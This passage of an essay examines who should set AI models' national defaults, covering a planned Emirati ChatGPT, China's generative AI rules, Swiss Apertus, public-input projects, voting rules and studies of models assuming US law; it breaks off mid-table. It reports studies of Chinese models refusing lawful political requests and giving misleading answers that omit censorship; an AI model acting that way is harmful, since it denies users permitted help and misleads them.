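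Versions for governments are the hardest to check. A researcher abroad may not have an account to test an app for one country's pupils, and OpenAI only encourages the ministry to be open about what it has changed. If OpenAI published the instructions behind each government's version, a teacher in Tallinn or Almaty could compare those instructions with the promises OpenAI makes to consumers.

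## The view that governments should set the defaults for their territory

Governments already decide what schools teach about a country's wars, how impartial broadcasters must be and which place names appear on official maps. Residents now ask AI models about all these subjects. On this view, a model's defaults are a public matter of the same kind, and the government responsible for a territory has a better claim to set them than a company in San Francisco.

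The case is strongest in democracies. If Danish parents dislike a new history curriculum, they can vote against the government, petition their member of parliament or go to the newspapers. They have no such influence over the employees of a foreign company. A government is also the best authority on some defaults. It writes the country's laws and exam syllabuses, so it can say which tenancy rules a model should assume when a resident asks about a deposit.

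Kazeev and Phan object that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They also argue that explicit principles can be easier to challenge than preferences hidden in training data. But companies can also choose bad norms, and a statute is explicit too, so neither point shows that a company should decide instead.

The comparison with schools and broadcasting is also weaker because a model answers adults in private on almost any subject, including the government's own record, while a curriculum takes up a few hours of a pupil's day and any parent can read the textbook. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can find and count deleted posts on social media, whereas only the user sees a model's refusal. Restrictions on a model also affect ordinary work such as drafting a letter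 or translating a leaflet. A government that controlled a model's defaults would therefore need to publish more about what it had done than it does for a television station.

### The United Arab Emirates as a customer

Semafor reported on the Emirati version of ChatGPT on 6 February 2026, the day OpenAI published its localization policy. OpenAI officials confirmed that the company was working on a fine-tuned version (one adapted through further training) for the country's government to use. OpenAI's partner was G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi.

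The more troubling details came from Semafor's unnamed sources. Several said the version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. Only one, who had worked on the project, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Semafor did not report that OpenAI had agreed to this. The details were still under discussion, and even the content restrictions were only a possibility.

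Ordinary ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibited certain content, and to tell users when that happened.

Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced a launch of the government version by early December 2026. On 2 November, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. The state news agency's account, published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a custom ChatGPT, an Arabic dialect or limits on content. Two of the agreements cover the national oil company and a state investment fund. A third covers converting government regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit and certificate applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that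 a pilot is already running on food imports and that officials make the final decisions.

The remaining agreement may be connected to the fine-tuned version. OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will promote the use of OpenAI's models in Emirati government, business and education for five years. A custom ChatGPT would fit those terms, but so would the standard product. A senior official told The National that the partnership with Abu Dhabi began early in 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). This matches the date of Semafor's report, but the official may have meant only the work on permits.

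The permit project is a good example of a default that a government should set, because Abu Dhabi wrote the import rules and officials can trace each of the system's assessments to a specific rule. A default political position has no comparable source that a user could check.

The argument from voters does not apply to the UAE. Its rulers inherit their positions, and its partly elected national council only advises them. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreign nationals, who cannot vote in the council's elections.

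OpenAI also has financial reasons to please the country's leaders. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. A G42-backed investment company bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. When OpenAI signed the November agreements, it was seeking a very large new funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). These ties don't show that OpenAI conceded anything on content, but they would give it more to lose financially if it refused a government request.

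### China as a regulator

The Emirati government is negotiating over a product for its own use, whereas China regulates every generative AI service that companies offer to the public on the mainland. The main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, as well as obscenity, ethnic hatred and "fake and harmful information". An earlier draft said that the content itself should embody the values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology* (2023). The final text applies the duty to providing and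 using the service, which is a little looser because each output does not have to express the values.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

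The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, gives engineers more specific guidance than a phrase such as "national unity". At least 90% of a sample of a model's output must be free of 31 listed risks. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also work to bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft it.

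In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions, 100 times each, to see how Chinese models handle politics. They tested some models in 2023 and others in 2025. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | about 36% |
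| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 0% to 2.8% |

DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. No Chinese rule requires that answer. The model may have simply made an error because its training data contained little about Liu, which would still be an indirect effect of censorship.

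The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They expected Chinese models' higher refusal rates to be concentrated in political requests. The difference was 18.4 percentage points in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they excluded two of the American models.

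Their other experiments are more convincing because they compare each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the places and the name of the government. A request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the places were in China. They were also more reluctant to help organize people than to help express an opinion, even when the organizers supported the government. General caution would not explain why the models treat Shanghai and Atlanta differently. The pattern fits earlier research on Chinese censors, which found that they worry more about collective action than about criticism. It does not show whether the law, the training data or company policy caused it.

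### Laws that require silence and laws that require speech

Much of China's Article 4 lists what providers must keep out, and democracies have similar laws. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up old newspaper notices about a debt in Google searches. Google had to remove the links from searches for his name, but the newspaper could keep the pages online. The EU later wrote a right to erasure into its data protection law.

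Kazeev and Phan regard even this "right to be forgotten" as requiring strategic incompleteness, which their definition of honesty rules out. They still expect AI developers to comply, because no large company will leave the European market over it. They advise developers to read such a law as narrowly as possible and to disclose how it affects the answer.

Disclosure works well for omissions. The rest of the answer can be entirely true and mislead readers only by seeming complete. A notice corrects that impression, and readers can look elsewhere.

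A notice can also reveal too much. If it appeared only when someone had asked for a link to be removed, anyone searching for that person's name would learn that they had something to hide. Google therefore shows a general notice on most European searches for a name, whether or not it has removed anything. OpenAI has promised a notice in each affected response, so it would face the same problem with questions about named people. Some legal restrictions, such as gag orders, prohibit the notice itself. For these, Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing a country-by-country description of the kinds of restriction that apply.

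A law that compels a false statement is harder to deal with. Suppose a government required models to state that a massacre never happened. A reader who saw only a general notice that local law had affected the answer would not know which sentence was false. A label on the sentence itself would help, but a government that wanted people to believe the claim would probably ban the label.

Kazeev and Phan note that a model can often decline to discuss the subject, so where the law permits silence, the developer can omit information instead of making a compelled statement. The Chinese standard restricts this option by requiring models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. A polite question about Taiwan's status is hardly extreme, so a model would apparently have to answer it without undermining "national unity". Liu and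 colleagues found that, in practice, Chinese models still refuse many political requests.

Omitting information is not always the less harmful option. One model in Pan and Xu's study answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. It did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A reader who knew nothing else would be badly misled. A notice would have helped, but the 2023 rules do not require one.

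### A publicly funded model in Switzerland

A government can also fund a model and let others decide how it answers. Researchers at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Anyone can download it, and its makers documented the training data and methods. They also wrote a charter to guide its answers to controversial questions, drawing on Swiss traditions such as consensus-building.

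Nobody in Switzerland has to use Apertus, and its charter does not apply to ChatGPT. Residents who dislike its defaults can choose another model or modify this one. But Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models, so most Swiss users probably still get their defaults from American companies. Although Apertus was publicly funded, the public did not control its defaults, since researchers wrote the charter and no voter approved it.

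Public funding does help with languages that companies neglect. Apertus's training data covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has only about 60,000 speakers. A state-backed model can also serve people far beyond the state that supports it. The UAE supports its own models, and in October 2026 an Abu Dhabi university and Inception42 presented Jais 3. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that the Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries.

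### People whom a government may not represent

A government that funds Romansh protects a minority, but other minorities need protection from their government. Article 4 of China's rules prohibits ethnic hatred and requires providers to prevent discrimination, but it also prohibits undermining national unity, and officials can apply that ban to a Uyghur who asks about relatives detained in Xinjiang. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including one about mass detention there. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political topics. Political censorship partly explained the low scores of models from two Chinese developers.

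Dissidents have the most to lose from defaults set by governments. Every government, including an elected one facing re-election, has an interest in how a model describes its record. Many democracies address this problem in broadcasting with an independent regulator, and a supporter of government defaults could ask for the same in AI. China's regulators are not independent of the government. Its rules also require providers to keep records of users who engage in illegal activities and to report them, so a dissident risks being reported as well as getting an unhelpful answer.

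The same worry arises in the UAE. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* cites a Wired investigation which reported that the government and a company called DarkMatter covertly surveilled journalists, human rights activists and opposition figures for years. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter. OpenAI's red lines rule out helping with mass surveillance, and there is no evidence that anyone plans to misuse conversations with ChatGPT. An Emirati activist would still have good reason not to confide in the government's version of ChatGPT.

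A territorial rule gives emigrants the defaults of the country they have moved to, which makes sense for tenancy law, but political restrictions from their home country can still reach them. According to Liu and colleagues, a restriction that a company applies on its own servers affects only that service, while one trained into the model remains wherever people download it. They found signs of trained-in restrictions, because openly available models also treated requests about China differently. A Chinese student in Toronto could therefore run into Beijing's limits in an app built in Canada. Using an American model may not avoid these limits entirely. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers questioned GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese and English and found the Chinese answers more favourable to Beijing.

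The view is hardest to apply where two states claim the same land. Beijing claims Taiwan, but its rules cover only services for the mainland public, and the Chinese standard even treats training data from Taiwan as coming from outside the border. But people in Taiwan can download Chinese models. Pan and Xu class Taiwan among the topics on which China censors particular viewpoints and publicizes its own, so a model may answer questions about Taiwan readily and give only Beijing's position. A low refusal rate would therefore not show that the answers were balanced.

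This view is harder to apply in Crimea, which Russia controls but most countries recognize as Ukrainian. A developer has to decide which government to treat as Crimea's before it can ask that government for the defaults. Google can show Russians and Ukrainians different borders, but that does not settle which version a resident of Crimea should get. If the developer follows whoever controls the territory, an invading army can change what a model tells the people who live there. If it follows international recognition, it will offer Crimeans a Ukrainian version that Russia can block.

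## The view that the people affected should decide

On this view, the people who live with a default have a better claim to set it than the company that sells the model or the government that regulates it. A developer that cannot tell which government represents Crimea could ask the people who live there, although they cannot answer freely under occupation. In most countries, a developer could ask residents.

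The argument for letting the people affected decide is that a national default applies to millions of people who did not choose it, and many of them will never change it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's CDDRL, a centre that studies democracy, states the underlying principle that anyone affected by a policy should be able to speak up about it and learn why the decision-makers chose it. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model's defaults "are powerful" and that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

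Asking people will not make them agree, so the view also needs a reason for those who lose to accept the result. Someone whose party loses a fair election usually accepts the new government without changing their mind about its policies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it in. A fair process gives no side an arbitrary advantage, and people who dislike its result may still be content with how it was reached.

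People who lose an election also accept the result because they may win the next one. A small religious or linguistic minority has no such prospect if the same majority always outvotes it. For such groups, the rule for combining votes matters as much as the right to vote.

There is some evidence that the public wants more control. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that citizens tend to prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies. They also tend to prefer international collaboration to national authority, which is evidence against assuming that the people affected would want each country to decide alone. However, the survey was about regulation, and people might feel differently about a model's default behavior.

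### What happened when researchers and companies asked

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people propose statements and vote on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements.

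The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. It did about as well as the other model in maths and language. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer.

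Both were test models. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, which it released in 2024. A small part of the public's input therefore reached a deployed model.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models and rate the answers. The ranking of the models depended on whom they asked. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell four places among Americans. No model satisfied most people. In the US sample, the best model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four.

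Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. Average satisfaction across the whole US sample tended to be higher when the choosers were 100 white Americans than when they were 100 representative Americans, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer looking only at the average would have missed this. The project produced PRISM, a dataset for other researchers, and did not change a deployed model.

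Quick surveys also collect opinions that people formed quickly. PRISM asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave, and they wrote about 40 words on average. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses these answers and treats them as "top of mind" preferences. Such answers are probably adequate for finding out whether people like formal replies, but less adequate for deciding how a model should discuss a civil war.

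*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, found that such studies offer people too narrow a choice of replies. It surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose between four replies to everyday requests. People disagreed widely within every country, whereas 21 leading models, writing in English, leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

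Suppose a grieving user would like a reply that draws on their faith. If a model generates four secular replies, the user can only pick the least bad one, and the developer will record a preference for secular comfort. In the usual method, a model writes each reply independently, and only 15% of the sets contained a reply that reflected traditional values. When the researchers told a single model to write four replies with diverse values, 60% did. They used the second method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. They published these comparisons as the Community Alignment dataset and reported no change to any of Meta's deployed models.

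OpenAI's August 2025 consultation had a more direct effect. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of several difficult prompts. They could explain their rankings in their own language but had to read English. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

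OpenAI's staff and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood them. The adopted changes were to go into the next Model Spec, which describes the behavior OpenAI aims for in its deployed models, but OpenAI did not report how much the models' answers changed. It also kept one set of defaults for every country and left "multiple defaults" to future work.

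Other projects give people more time to think. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample reads balanced briefing material, questions experts and talks in small groups, taking surveys before and after. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes one that Meta sponsored in October 2024, with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The organizers ran it as five separate deliberations. Another 1,033 people took only the surveys, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussion from other changes in opinion.

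In a later forum, held in November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, including whether agents should adapt to local culture. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardized ones. However, they wanted agents to ask about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language, which is how software usually chooses a locale.

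The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners in this forum. It says academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance. Neither Meta nor Stanford names a product that changed because of the forum. More companies were due to join another forum in 2026.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports on the largest effort, six "Global Dialogues" in 2025 with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. The organization says that Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry used the findings, and that its tests of AI models influenced how companies tuned and released them. It does not identify any affected model or specific change, and it has an interest in showing that its work matters.

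Running a deliberation in every country would be expensive, so Google DeepMind researchers tested whether AI agents could speak for people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. They could join the discussion, brief an agent to argue for them, or give their views to a single AI that then decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Briefing an agent closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct participation. But people who joined the discussion were talking with four AI agents, so the experiment cannot show how they would rate a discussion with their neighbours.

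In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence on the outcome. If people used such agents to set a country's defaults, those who knew how to instruct them well could gain an advantage that one person, one vote is supposed to prevent.

### How the voting rule changes the result

Anthropic's experiment did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis's software first sorted the participants into groups with similar voting records, and found two. Each statement *s* then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of people who agree with it in each group *g*:

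*GAC*(*s*) = ∏ *P*(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over all groups *g*

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in the first group supports a statement and nobody in the second does, it scores zero, however large the first group is. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.723, which gave the public's list as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's.

The rule matters most when a minority is concentrated in one region and wants something different from everyone else. Suppose 80% of a country's people are mostly secular and 20% live in a religious region. A developer must choose a model's default reply when a user says that a parent has died. The model could give secular comfort, offer religious comfort, or express sympathy and ask what would help. Suppose also that 1,000 people, drawn from the two groups in proportion to their size, mark every default they would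 accept.

| Default reply | Rest of the country (800 people) | Region (200 people) | Whole country | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular comfort | 70% | 15% | 59% | 0.105 |
| Religious comfort | 20% | 80% | 32% | 0.160 |
| Sympathy and a question | 55% | 65% | 57% | 0.358 |

Under majority rule, secular comfort wins with 590 votes to 570 for asking, although 85% of the region finds it unacceptable. Under the group-aware rule, asking wins. Most people in both places accept asking, and only 20 fewer people accept it overall than accept secular comfort.

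With separate variants, the region gets religious comfort and everyone else gets secular comfort. This gives 720 people a default they accept, the highest total of the three. But 40 people in the region, a minority within a minority, do not want religious comfort. Someone from the region who moves to the capital gets the secular reply just when they might most want the religious one. Separate variants apply majority rule in each place, so they work best when nearly everyone there agrees.

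The group-aware rule has weaknesses too. It ranks religious comfort above secular comfort, although nearly twice as many people accept the secular reply, because it gives a group of 200 as much weight as a group of 800. None of the three options reaches Anthropic's threshold of 0.723, so if the developer insisted on it, the existing default would stay. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. A statement with 90% support in every group passes with three groups, at 0.729, but fails with four, at 0.656.

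Most of all, the result depends on how voters are grouped. Polis groups people by how they vote on all the statements, so voters from one region may not form their own group. If the software found two groups with the same mix of regional and other voters, secular comfort would score 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.348 and asking would score 0.325. The majority would win again, even though the rule is meant to restrain it.

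*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is "a kind of rule by the majority". The objection is only partly fair to Anthropic's experiment, since the larger group could not impose a principle that the smaller one rejected. But it does apply to any minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

Anthropic's participants also had an easier task than the one in this example. Most of their statements were about things like being respectful, and there was little polarization. Nobody asked them what a model should do when two principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. Agreement may be possible on harder subjects. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what makes an AI politically biased, and reports over 70% consensus across the groups. But it is easier to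 agree on what counts as bias than on the answer to a political question.

### Five tests of a legitimate decision

Political philosophers have long asked when people have good reason to accept a decision they dislike. The first condition is standing, which means that the people bound by a decision can take part in it or choose someone who does. The decision also needs public reasons. John Rawls held that citizens who use political power over one another owe each other reasons that the others could reasonably accept. Jürgen Habermas wanted the better argument to prevail over bargaining power, which is possible only if people can hear the argument.

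An appeal lets people challenge a decision after it goes wrong, with the challenge preferably heard by someone who didn't make the decision. Protection for minorities rules out some outcomes even when a majority wants them. Finally, people may be able to override the decision or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and a customer who can easily leave has less need to complain.

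| Test | CLDR vote | Company policy | Government order | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Anyone can join, but organizations have much more weight | Outsiders can comment, and staff decide | Citizens vote in a democracy, but most foreign residents cannot | Everyone has a chance of selection, but few take part |
| Public reasons | Public requests for changes and a tool that explains each vote | Published rules and some reasons, but private reviews | Published laws, but informal pressure can stay secret | Good if the sponsor publishes the briefing and the results |
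| Appeal | A new request or a vote in the next cycle | Feedback to the same company | Courts, where they are independent | Usually none, because the panel disbands |
| Protection of minorities | Separate data for each language, but little within one | Whatever limits the company adopts | Constitutional rights, where courts enforce them | Depends on the sample and the voting rule |
| Leaving or overriding | Easy for software makers, and often for users | Easy for many defaults, unless a school or employer chose the product | Difficult, especially if the state blocks foreign models | Depends on who carries out the decision |

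Danish users who dislike ChatGPT's policies can stop using it in a minute, though they have no vote on those policies. They cannot opt out of Danish law, but they can vote for the legislators who make it. Where a government holds no free elections and controls the courts, residents may be unable to opt out of the law or change it.

OpenAI's policy does reasonably well on public reasons, since the company publishes its rules and says it has made many changes because of public feedback. The policy does badly on appeal, because the people who review complaints work for the company that wrote the rules. OpenAI's 2025 consultation improved standing a little, but the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and kept the final decision. It acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

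A citizens' panel seems to have the strongest claim to decide, since a random sample can include people who would never join a company's forum or lobby a ministry. But a representative national panel of 250 would have only about five members from a minority that makes up 2% of the population, too few to reveal disagreements within that group. Critics of deliberation also point out that confident, high-status speakers tend to dominate discussions, so panel members may not have equal influence.

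Panels also have no power of their own. A company that sponsors one can pick the questions and ignore the answers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Landemore is writing about how fast AI should develop, but the same independence would help with defaults. Somebody would still have to make companies comply with the assembly's decisions, and governments are the obvious candidates.

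Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. None of the public-input projects gave participants a way to hold the company to account if it ignored them. A company could make a modest improvement by promising in advance to answer every recommendation publicly and to let the panel meet again to judge the answers. The company could still reject recommendations, but it would be harder to hide that it had done so.

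Even a well-run panel could choose something harmful. Supporters of a floor would therefore let people decide only within fixed limits, which revives the complaint that the limits come from one culture. OpenAI already works this way, as it is less likely to accept public proposals about rules that rank higher in its Model Spec.

### Why people accept CLDR

Large companies have most of the voting weight in CLDR's decisions on major languages, so CLDR would be judged poorly if all that mattered was who had the right to decide. Yet every major operating system relies on its data, and WordPress's developers switched to it partly to avoid a political dispute.

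Some of this acceptance comes from ignorance, since few people who see the name of a month on their phone know that anyone voted on it. Programmers do know, and they could object or build a rival database, but they have good reasons not to.

The stakes are usually low. A clumsy abbreviation for September annoys people but rarely harms them. Apple and Google also want Danish customers to find their phones natural to use, and corporate votes are less worrying when the companies want roughly what the users want. The names of disputed places are the exception, and they are also the software defaults people complain about most.

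Anyone can download the data, see what changed and publish a corrected copy. The Unicode Consortium never modifies a version after releasing it, so critics and software makers can be sure they are looking at the same values. It does not act on complaints on its mailing lists, but a formal request leaves a record that others can find.

Overrides are easy as well, for software makers and often for users, so CLDR's decisions bind hardly anyone who objects strongly enough to act.

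The stakes are as low as in software localization only for an AI model's simplest defaults, such as spelling and date formats. A company-dominated vote like CLDR's would probably be good enough for those. It would be a poor way to decide how a model advises someone about a dying parent or describes a war, because a company may want to please a government and a bad answer can do real harm.

The openness of software localization carries over only in part to AI models. OpenAI lets anyone copy and adapt the Model Spec, but outsiders cannot inspect the training that produces the behaviour. Even when a developer releases the whole model for download, people have to ask it many questions to infer its default on something like family duty.

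Users can override an AI model's defaults by saying what they want in ordinary language, but models follow such instructions imperfectly, as the experiment with British English showed, and users first have to notice that there is something to override. A date in the wrong format is easy to spot, but a user advised to put a career before a widowed father has no way of knowing that a version for another country would have given the opposite advice. The forum participants in India and the United States who wanted agents to ask about their preferences had a sensible answer, since a question shows users that they have a choice to make.

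## Whether a user's country or language is a good guide to what the user needs

A national default can be wrong for an individual user, no matter how fairly a company, government or citizens' panel sets it. On one view, a model should therefore rely mostly on the user's answers and settings, and guess from region only when it has neither.

The best argument for asking users is that they usually know the missing fact. A Polish nurse who rents a flat in Oslo knows that the flat is in Norway, whatever language the nurse writes in. Asking also serves people whose needs are unusual for their country, which no national default can do.

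However, constant questions are tiresome. Wang and Suresh, who favour asking, accept that it slows conversations and may burden newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms. Some people, such as those without legal residence, also have good reason not to say where they live.

Asking the user doesn't remove every default either. The model still has to choose which options to offer and what to do if the user ignores the question. It also asks only about things it recognizes as uncertain. If it assumes that adults live apart from their parents, it will never ask whether this user does. How often a model should ask therefore depends on how good its guesses are.

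### What models assume when a question names no country

Wang and Suresh tested those guesses for law and public services. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as income tax, overtime and patients' rights, and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Each prompt had an English and a Mandarin Chinese version. They gave both versions to four American models and three Chinese ones, and varied the system prompt, which is a developer's standing instruction to a model. They ran each model with no system prompt, with one that asked for helpful, direct and concise answers, and with one that demanded a single best answer.

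This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model wrote which answer, labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly used. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them. The table pools the results from all seven models.

| Instruction to the model | English questions answered with US rules | Chinese questions answered with Chinese rules |
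|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give a single answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without instructions, the models answered about seven in ten English questions by comparing countries or speaking in general terms. Requiring a single answer tripled the share of English answers that used US rules. In Chinese, the models assumed Chinese rules about half the time in every condition, including when they had no instructions.

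Language mattered more than where the developer was based. The Chinese models applied US rules to 81.1% of English questions when they had to give a single answer, compared with 69.6% for the American models. All seven models leaned the same way, but to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used US rules for 25% of English questions and Gemini 3 Flash for 53.9%. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found a similar pattern in cultural values. None of the eight models it tested aligned strongly with China, although two were developed there.

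Wang and Suresh acknowledge several limits. They measured what models wrote, not whether users noticed a wrong assumption or acted on it. Their prompts were bare phrases, whereas in a real conversation the user may mention a city or the model may ask a follow-up question. They covered only two languages and seven models. They also cannot show that language alone caused the difference, because translation changes the wording and providers may add hidden instructions. The test probably overstates how often people get the wrong country's rules, but it is good evidence of which country models tend to assume when language is their only clue.

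Whether that lean is a mistake depends on who is asking. Most people who write in Chinese live in mainland China, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, so a question to Claude in Chinese may well come from Singapore or Toronto. The lean in English can also produce wrong answers for people who have never moved. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that had applied US rules to Canadians.

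### The customs a model starts from

*The Culture Within* found that models' advice on manners fits Anglophone customs best when a prompt names no country. The researchers also compared the internal activity of three models with and without a country named in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the activity least in all three. The more a country's name changed the activity, the more it tended to improve the advice. This suggests that the models assume a country close to the United States when none is named. However, these were fairly small open models, and every prompt was in English, which is a mild hint of an Anglophone setting.

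Larger models show a similar pattern. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

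Those default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default therefore reflects how a model represents America, which may not suit Americans particularly well either.

A system can identify a user's country correctly and still be wrong about what is customary there. Even when the right society was named, the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or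 reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about the first two.

### Language compared with a stated country

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separates the effect of a user's language from that of a country the user names. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as one in which an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. The prompts were in English or the local language, and either included a sentence such as "I am from India" or named no country. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

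| Language of the prompt | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
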